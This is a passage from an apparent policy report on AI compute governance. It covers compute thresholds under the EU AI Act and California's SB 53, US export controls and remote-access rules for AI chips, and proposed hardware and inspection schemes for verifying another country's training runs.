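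In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, used problems like these to argue against compute thresholds in general. She noted that small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and that techniques applied after training improve models with little extra compute. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly to support a fixed threshold, and that governments had not justified the ones they chose. If governments still insisted on using compute, she recommended thresholds that were adjusted as the field changed, and an index that combined compute with other measures of risk.

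Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that it was an imperfect proxy for risk and should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. But compute correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. They therefore recommended using it as a first filter to bring models to the regulator's attention and prompt tests, which would then inform any precautions.

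These positions are less opposed than they look, because much depends on what the law requires once a model crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to send a notification and submit to some tests, wrongly including a harmless model is a small burden. Hooker's objection is stronger against a law that attaches expensive duties directly to the number. It is also stronger when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the threshold then fails to select that model for further scrutiny.

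The EU has partly built the kind of filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. A provider can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact warrant it. But the provider cannot get an exemption by showing that its safeguards work, and it has to comply while the Commission considers its argument. It must therefore reduce risks, as well as test the model, before anyone has confirmed that the model is dangerous.

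SB 53 gives regulators no comparable way to add or remove individual models. California's legislators wrote in the law's preamble that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also come to pose catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need more legislation. Waiting avoids burdening small companies, but a new law would probably arrive well after the first such model.

Compute thresholds can also miss narrow models, which Sastry and colleagues list among the limits of compute governance. The American executive order addressed one kind by setting a lower threshold for biological models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models would probably not cover a specialised biology model that could not generate language, images or video, however much compute its training used.

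Governments still have good reason to watch the largest models first. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argued that better algorithms also help the biggest developers, who will therefore usually discover a new capability before anyone else can reproduce it with less compute. Testing the largest models would give a government some warning. On the figures above, it could have two years, or only eight months, before a capability becomes available at a tenth of the training compute. Eight months is very little time to pass a law, but it may be enough to fix vulnerable software or tell laboratories what to look for.

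### Raising the number

Reaching a given capability takes less compute over time, but the largest training runs keep growing. If their compute keeps doubling every six months, the average rate given earlier, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models over time, including many that are no longer near the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

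The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The same list gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which would have been the obvious way to make the law depend less on compute.

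The first amendment to the AI Act, in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but left the systemic-risk duties on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. In November the Act's scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to dangerous models, met to plan its first work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control among the topics, but not a new compute threshold, so the threshold still appears to be 10^25 floating-point operations.

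The European Commission can quickly change a threshold set in its own guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, shows that the general-purpose threshold rose from 10^22 FLOP in the draft to 10^23 in the final version, about three months after the consultation opened. The Commission explained that some of its reference models had come from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think the law should cover. The change reflected a decision about whom to regulate, not new evidence about where danger begins.

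Whether 10^26 would be a better threshold for systemic risk depends on the threshold's purpose. The Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise, so under this definition the threshold should rise too. The developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 model could already plausibly argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. But if the aim is to catch any model that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon, the falling amount of compute needed to train such a model is a reason to lower the threshold. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long. Keeping 10^25 for notification and using test results to decide on the heavier duties would come closer to serving both.

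From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on updating the law's definitions, and the legislature decides whether to act on them. The department must consider international standards, whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify whether they are covered. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition where that fits the law's purpose.

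### A common number, method or form

If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, it would match those of California, New York and South Korea, but the same model could still be above the threshold under one law and below it under another. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for ordinary training and another 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. The total under the Commission's method is 1.1 × 10^26, just above the threshold. California's definition lists what the total "shall include" without mentioning synthetic data, so the developer could argue that the total there is only 8 × 10^25. Raising the EU threshold would also mean that models like the 3.6 × 10^25 one no longer triggered the compute threshold in any of these jurisdictions.

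A shared counting method would be more useful, and each country could still set its own threshold. The Commission's guidelines are the most developed candidate, and other governments could adopt their clear rules on discarded data and merged models in their own guidance. Their treatment of distillation is harder to recommend, because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, which is the largest part of the compute that the student model benefits from.

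Governments may not need to agree on how to count training compute if developers report its parts separately. Developers could use a common form to report the compute used in the first training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any merged models, along with the identity of any teacher model. Each government could then add up the parts its own law includes. The EU already asks providers for a total to two significant figures and a description of how they estimated it, so the form would mostly add detail there. California would have to create a new duty, because SB 53 does not require developers to include training compute in their public reports and leaves them to work out for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold.

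SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that follows the federal rule then complies with both. This one-way recognition is a small model for cooperation, though it covers only US federal rules. Extending it to compute reports filed in Brussels would require new legislation, but California and the EU would not have to agree on a threshold first.

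Under any of these arrangements, developers would still supply the figures themselves. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the American rules included an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant training run. A common form would at least let governments notice when a company gave them different figures for the same model, but it would not expose a company that gave them all the same false figure.

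## Controls on exported chips and rented computing power

Export controls apply to chips before anyone trains a model on them, so they do not depend on developers being honest about their training runs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has persuaded or pressed several allies into adopting related rules. Governments have aligned these controls more closely than most other rules on compute. But the controls are meant to keep computing power from a rival, which does not necessarily make any AI model safer.

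### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, first has to define which chips it means. A manufacturer can easily rename a product, so BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = S \times b$$

Here S is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. This is more than three times the main limit of 4,800.

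The 2022 rule also covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with one based on "performance density", as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. A chip's performance density is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The limit is 5.92 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. A chip with a TPP of only 2,400 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 8, so the control covers it. Without this test, a manufacturer could have sold clusters of small chips in place of large ones.

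The seller of a controlled chip then checks the destination and, if the rules require it, applies for a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review the applicant has a real chance of approval.

Sellers also have to check who will use the chips. A sale to a company in Singapore may need a licence if the seller knows the chips are going to China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" here includes being aware of a high probability that they are, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

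Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, so an ordinary control on goods leaving the United States would miss them. The US government therefore also claims authority over some foreign-made goods under the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment can need an American licence even when a Taiwanese company is selling it to a Chinese one. The rule works in practice because TSMC depends on American tools and customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this approach. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs counts two new rules of this kind in the package, along with controls on the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips.

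### The Netherlands, Japan and the Wassenaar Arrangement

China could escape a ban on chip sales by making its own chips, but it would need machines that only a few countries build. When the United States restricted exports by its own toolmakers in October 2022, Chinese factories could still buy from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American companies were losing sales without much effect on China, so Washington had an urgent reason to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose similar controls.

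The obvious forum was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has kept common lists of sensitive goods since 1996. But the group changes its lists only by consensus, and its members include Russia as well as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russia had strong reason to block a Western proposal. The founding document also rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states, which makes it an awkward basis for a policy about China. Even when members agree on a list, each makes its own licensing decisions.

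The three governments instead reached an understanding in early 2023 but did not publish a text. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list that July, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. Neither law named China. In October the United States added equipment to its own list, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq. The lists had become more alike, but each government still issued its own licences.

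The lists still differed, and the United States used its claimed authority over foreign-made goods to fill one of the gaps. Its October 2023 rule covered two older ASML models that the Dutch controls had left out, on the grounds that the machines contained some American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to those models, so it again decided whether they could be exported from the Netherlands. In December 2024 the United States exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan from one of its new foreign-product rules. A country that adopts similar controls can thus keep the United States from applying American law to its companies.

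The United States offers the same bargain on friendlier terms for quantum computers and some chipmaking technology. Since 2024, it has allowed their export without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, including Britain. This is close to mutual recognition, and it did not need Russia's agreement.

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, is less friendly to allies. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reported that the April version gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions on chipmaking tools, after which the United States would apply its own to their companies. Under the December version, the United States would still negotiate first and then impose its controls abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Lawmakers softened one provision, which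 would let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission. China is expected to provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, so a matching rule would cost the Netherlands much more than it would most signatories. The Dutch and French governments strongly oppose the bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

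In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers of access to AI chips. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off. The other countries, about 120 of them, would face quotas.

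The default quota for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could double it. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, did not count against the quota. Large cloud companies from the top tier could apply for a general authorisation to build abroad without separate licences, but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

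The rule also controlled the parameters, or "weights", of some finished models, which no American export rule had done before. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Order 14110, unless the developer had published the weights. A company could not have avoided the chip quotas by training a model at home and sending the weights abroad. In 2026 the US government again treated models as exports when it limited foreign access to some finished models.

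Allies objected to the tiers. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, so Poland and Portugal faced quotas that France and Germany did not, even though the EU is meant to be a single market. The European Commission argued that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were also in the middle tier. Nvidia and Oracle warned that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. This argument served the companies' interests, but it was not absurd, because a country with a quota has a reason to look for a second supplier even if it does not need one yet.

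On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with the countries in the second tier. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it in November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers the removal and the rule that replaced it.

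The Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt so far to set worldwide terms for computing power, and the US government wrote it alone. Its quotas would have encouraged other countries to align with American security standards. But the US ranked its allies before negotiating with them, which gave many of them a grievance, and the next administration had little reason to defend its predecessor's ranking.

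### Selling the H200 to China

American policy on direct sales to China then loosened. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and must not reduce the supply available to those customers. Buyers have to screen their own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips, which incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country.

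Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in January that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that selling an older chip would slow China's effort to replace American chips, while the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations remained unavailable there.

The number of H200s reaching China depended more on Beijing than on Washington. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips but had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Beijing was promoting domestic chips and reportedly worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong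 Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, although several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these licensed products to China, and gave no reason. Direct sales have mostly ceased, though they remain legal under conditions because the licensing policy is still in place.

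Congress may narrow the policy again. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported chips or monitor inventories of them. According to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach both bills, along with the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed the latest one. Even if it did, the tracking requirement might not start immediately, since a March version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose it.

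### Renting abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced AI chips can rent time on them in Malaysia, train a model there and download it, so no controlled hardware enters China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of these chips as American controls tightened. Some of the chips were probably being smuggled to China, but companies could profit from the rest, apparently without breaking the law.

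In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. That phrase left it unclear whether the rule covered chips rented to such an entity. BIS had earlier advised cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user.

The Commerce Department first tried to deal with rentals through a know-your-customer rule, which it proposed in January 2024. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This would have told the government who was renting, but would not by itself have stopped anyone. The proposal drew on a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and on Executive Order 14110. The department had not issued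 a final rule when President Trump revoked Order 14110, and it appears not to have issued one since.

Order 14110 also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power to the government. Such a cluster needs about 100,000 H100s. At full speed, it would reach the order's other threshold, 10^26 operations, in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, it would take 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days. The order thus required reports on any site that could produce a reportable model in about a month. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have a combined peak speed nearly six times the 10^20 threshold, though nobody planned to connect them all in one place.

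A developer could have stayed below the hardware threshold by using a cluster half the size for 58 days, at the same utilisation. Training would still have exceeded 10^26 operations, so the developer would have had to report the model but not the cluster. The cluster definition also covered only machines in a single data centre, and developers have since learned to spread training over several.

The replacement arrived on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later as an interim final rule, which applies while the agency collects comments. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give a company based in a restricted country more than 12 million TPP. The restricted group is Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent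 is based in the restricted group, and the limit applies to the combined computing power of "linked" data centres that share work. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers indirect customers, so a European company that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company can trigger the licence requirement.

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. For 16-bit numbers, this equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the speed threshold in Order 14110. At 40% utilisation, someone renting this much computing power would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP and just over a year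 to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and it is low for frontier training, but a useful model can take much less computing power. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 time to train its V3 model in 2024, which 750 such chips could supply in about five months. A low limit also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals, although the supplier would still have to find out that the tenants were working together.

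The rule also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it starts using installed chips for a restricted customer. A London data centre that bought its chips years ago, without this condition, could now need a US licence to take on a Chinese tenant. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before delivering more chips. In effect, BIS has imposed a know-your-customer rule on foreign data centres through their chip suppliers.

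The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence where an American-owned competitor in Malaysia does not, which looks a lot like the old second tier.

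BIS's legal power to do all this is unsettled. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority over cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, such as those where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies which broke the rule should report themselves. A court may not accept this reading of the rule. The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access, which could settle part of the question.

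### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has also been building a coalition around the supply chain. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership on chips, minerals, energy and data centres, at a summit in Washington. KBS World's *Pax Silica* lists the eight countries that attended. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration, and the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates joined later. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries in the group by mid-2026, plus the EU and Taiwan.

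The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, but not to have the same policies. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a Euronews report that the European Commission confirmed the document was a political statement without legal force. France had described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

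Ten countries signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, on 15 November 2026. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and the means of producing them, whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a serious advantage. Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, communications, energy and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration in full.

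These definitions are much too broad for a customs officer to use in deciding what to stop. The declaration contains no list of controlled chips, no common standard for licences and no penalty, so it does not bind anyone to restrict a sale. It provides for working groups, and the US State Department has proposed five, including ones on supply-chain cooperation and on security and resilience. These groups could eventually produce a common control list. The signatories have not agreed on a name for the technology, and a footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

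Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, Anews reported, citing a US official's remarks to the Financial Times. None appears to have signed by early December. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported difficulties three days before the ceremony. The Netherlands' absence matters most because ASML's machines are the one bottleneck no other member can replace.

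Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November, and the next day BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licences. So the signatories' "shared endeavor" does not yet include trusting one another's customs checks. An agreement that exempted countries with good enforcement from licensing would give governments a much better reason to align than a declaration does.

### Have the controls worked?

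Supporters of the controls can point to how hard Chinese companies have tried to evade them. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. An earlier case involved routes through Thailand and Malaysia. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, said at least eight smuggling networks had deals above $100 million. People do not pay smugglers for goods they can easily buy, so the cases suggest that the controls create a real shortage. They also show that a lot of chips get through, though prosecutions are a poor guide to how many because they involve only the people who got caught.

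NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* cites a forecast from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued for tight controls. Before the November rule, the institute expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. If this is roughly right, renting would have supplied at least four times as much computing power as smuggling. Tracking the location of chips would do little about renting, because rented chips are where their owners say they are. The new rule therefore addresses the larger gap, provided that BIS can enforce it in data centres on several continents.

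Critics argue that the controls have pushed China to build its own industry. Tom's Hardware describes significant progress by Huawei's Ascend 910C, which still trails Nvidia's chips but is good enough for many uses. When the November rule came out, shares in Chinese AI developers fell and those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, which suggests that investors expected the rule to hurt China's AI developers and help its chipmakers. It is hard to know what China would have done without the controls. Its government was subsidising domestic chips long before 2022, and in 2026 it turned away H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

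The H200 episode weakens the theory that selling China older chips keeps it dependent, because Beijing anticipated this and limited imports. The episode is weaker evidence that Chinese chips are good enough. Internet companies were still buying H200s in batches of about 10,000 when they could, and a government may accept slower AI development for a few years in exchange for independence later. In that case, restrictions on chipmaking tools matter more, because a ban on foreign chips continues to hurt China if its factories cannot make enough advanced ones. This is why the disagreement with the Netherlands is so important.

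The controls also expose the United States and its partners to retaliation. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China dominates the supply of rare earths and several other minerals that electronics and weapons need, so Japan or Germany could lose supplies over an American rule that neither had a vote on. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* notes that China's suspension of one set of rare-earth restrictions expires on 10 January 2027, and that a similar truce on gallium, germanium and antimony expires in November 2027.

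The controls have probably made large amounts of advanced computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from training capable models. It is very hard to say how much the controls have delayed China's AI progress. The delay also depends on policies that have changed almost every year, from a ban on the best chips to worldwide quotas, then licensed sales, then limits on renting.

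### Aligned for security, but for safety?

Under the November rule, a customer's access to computing power depends on where it has its headquarters, not on what it is training or whether anyone has tested the result. The only exception based on use is a commercial one, for systems that recommend products or content. An American or British company could rent 100,000 chips and train a dangerous model on them without triggering the rule. If every member of Pax Silica adopted the rule unchanged, none would learn any more about the models its own companies were building.

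Such controls arguably help with safety indirectly. If they keep frontier developers few and concentrated in a few friendly countries, a safety agreement needs fewer parties, and a comfortable lead might allow time for testing. But the rules do not oblige a leading developer to use its lead this way. The controls may also make it harder to reach an agreement with China, whose developers are the most important outside the coalition. The November rule came out days before the American and Chinese governments were due to hold their first dialogue on AI safety, and NDTV Profit suggested that the dispute over hardware might affect the talks.

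The rule's administrative requirements are more promising. Enforcing it requires data centres to know their customers, record how much computing power each one uses and add up the totals across linked sites. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. A regulator looking for unreported training runs would want almost the same records. Order 14110 showed how a government could use them for safety, by pairing them with reports on the models.

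To achieve the same with today's controls, governments would have to drop the nationality test and ask about large training runs by anyone, including their own companies. They would also have to let safety regulators see the information that data centres now collect for export officials. Neither step requires new technology, but the first would impose duties on American developers, and the administration that wrote the November rule has shown much more interest in restricting China's use of chips than in regulating its own companies' use.

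## How one country could check another's use of computing power

A government can order its own data centres to keep records and send officials to read them, but it has no such authority abroad. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would need another way to check whether the other complied. Watching the buildings would not be enough, because a forbidden run uses the same chips, electricity and cooling as a permitted one and may differ only in its code and data. Full access for foreign inspectors would show whether a country had complied, but it would also expose the model's weights, the training data and any military work on the same machines. A workable check has to confirm compliance while revealing very little else.

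Arms control gives some reason to think that countries could check each other's use of computing power. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with uranium centrifuges are using them to make reactor fuel and not material for bombs, which the same machines could produce. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapts this kind of inspection to AI chips (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). He assumes that a government may cheat, but only if it can still appear to comply. Refusing an inspection would therefore be a sign of guilt, as it is in a financial audit.

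### Snapshots, inspections and a training record

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights and updates it at every training step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work at random moments and copies these weights to storage the owner controls. It also computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the copy. The chip keeps the hash in protected memory or sends it to a server the inspectors trust. An inspector who later receives the copy can check that it produces the same hash, but cannot work out the weights from the hash alone.

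The inspectors choose chips at random from a register of all the chips the country owns. They check each chip's serial number, read the hashes and look for signs that someone has tampered with the logging. A country that does not want foreigners in its data centres could send the selected servers to a neutral site with their storage removed.

A hash does not show what kind of run produced it, so the developer must also keep a training transcript. This contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. The verifier instead picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, reruns the training between them and tests whether

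$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

Here W_{i+k} is the developer's recorded weights k training steps after checkpoint i, and W′_{i+k} is the weights the verifier gets by rerunning those steps. The tolerance ε is necessary because small hardware effects make the weights diverge even when the developer has reported its training honestly. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns ten of them, the check uses about 1% of the computing power of the original training.

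To protect its secrets, the developer at first hands over only hashes of the transcript, which would reveal any later change to it. It then loads the real files into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both governments accept and that has no outside connection. The verifier's program runs there and reports only whether the transcript is genuine and the run followed the rules. Besides counting compute, the program could search the training data for banned material or test what the finished model can do.

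The transcript check is the least finished part of the scheme. It builds on "proof of learning", a 2021 method for proving who trained a model, but researchers later produced false records that passed. A government with a secret to keep would also have more resources than an ordinary cheat, and might spend more on a false record than on the training itself. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. In the meantime, inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, and developers could commit to their data and settings before training. Committing in advance is hard with some kinds of reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data as it goes.

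### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If a share q of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors choose n chips at random, the probability of picking at least one that took part is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With q at 1%, each pick has a 99% chance of missing. Three hundred picks all miss with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips. The number of picks needed hardly depends on how many chips the country has, so 300 are enough for a stock of 100,000 or a million, as long as the run used 1% of it. If the run used only 0.1%, inspectors would need about 3,000 picks.

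A large training run could realistically occupy 1% of a country's AI chips. At 40% utilisation, training the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from earlier sections would take 10,000 H100s about 15 weeks, and 10,000 is 1% of the stock in a country that owns a million of them.

A chip used in the run is useful as evidence only if it also holds a snapshot from that run. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Accounting for chips without a snapshot lowers the detection probability for 300 picks from 95.1% to 94.3%, and 314 picks bring it back to 95%. Snapshots from before the run reached the legal limit do not show a violation, so he promises detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations can do the calculation with half the legal limit.

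Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month, with 90% probability, among 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100 would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. His chip count is already out of date. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would raise the number of inspectors to about 470 if those chips were as fast as the ones he assumed. That would still be a modest international agency. Catching a much smaller run, the size of GPT-3's (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP), among 10 million H100s would take far more inspections, about 2.4 million a year.

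All these probabilities assume a complete register, trustworthy logs and random selection. If 5% of a country's chips are missing from the register and the forbidden run used only those, q is zero for the registered chips, and inspecting every one would find nothing. The logs are trustworthy only if the firmware recorded what it should have and inspectors would notice any tampering. Shavit also accepts at the start that the firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other software that runs on AI chips, such as climate models. He would therefore exempt some chips, and the 95% would apply only to those the country put under monitoring.

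### A processor that watches the chip

Shavit's inspectors might find a forbidden run only after it has finished. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could check the work continuously and, if governments wanted, stop it. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the report.

The design, flexHEG for short, seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which can encrypt them, keep count of the chip's work and sign statements about that work. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret signing key, so the device can no longer produce valid statements. The circuit could also disable the AI chip permanently.

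During training, the guarantee processors attach a receipt to each partial result, recording how many FLOP went into it. If three devices contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the processors can add these to get 9 × 10^24 and disclose only that the model took less than 10^25 FLOP. The other government does not learn the exact total or anything about the data.

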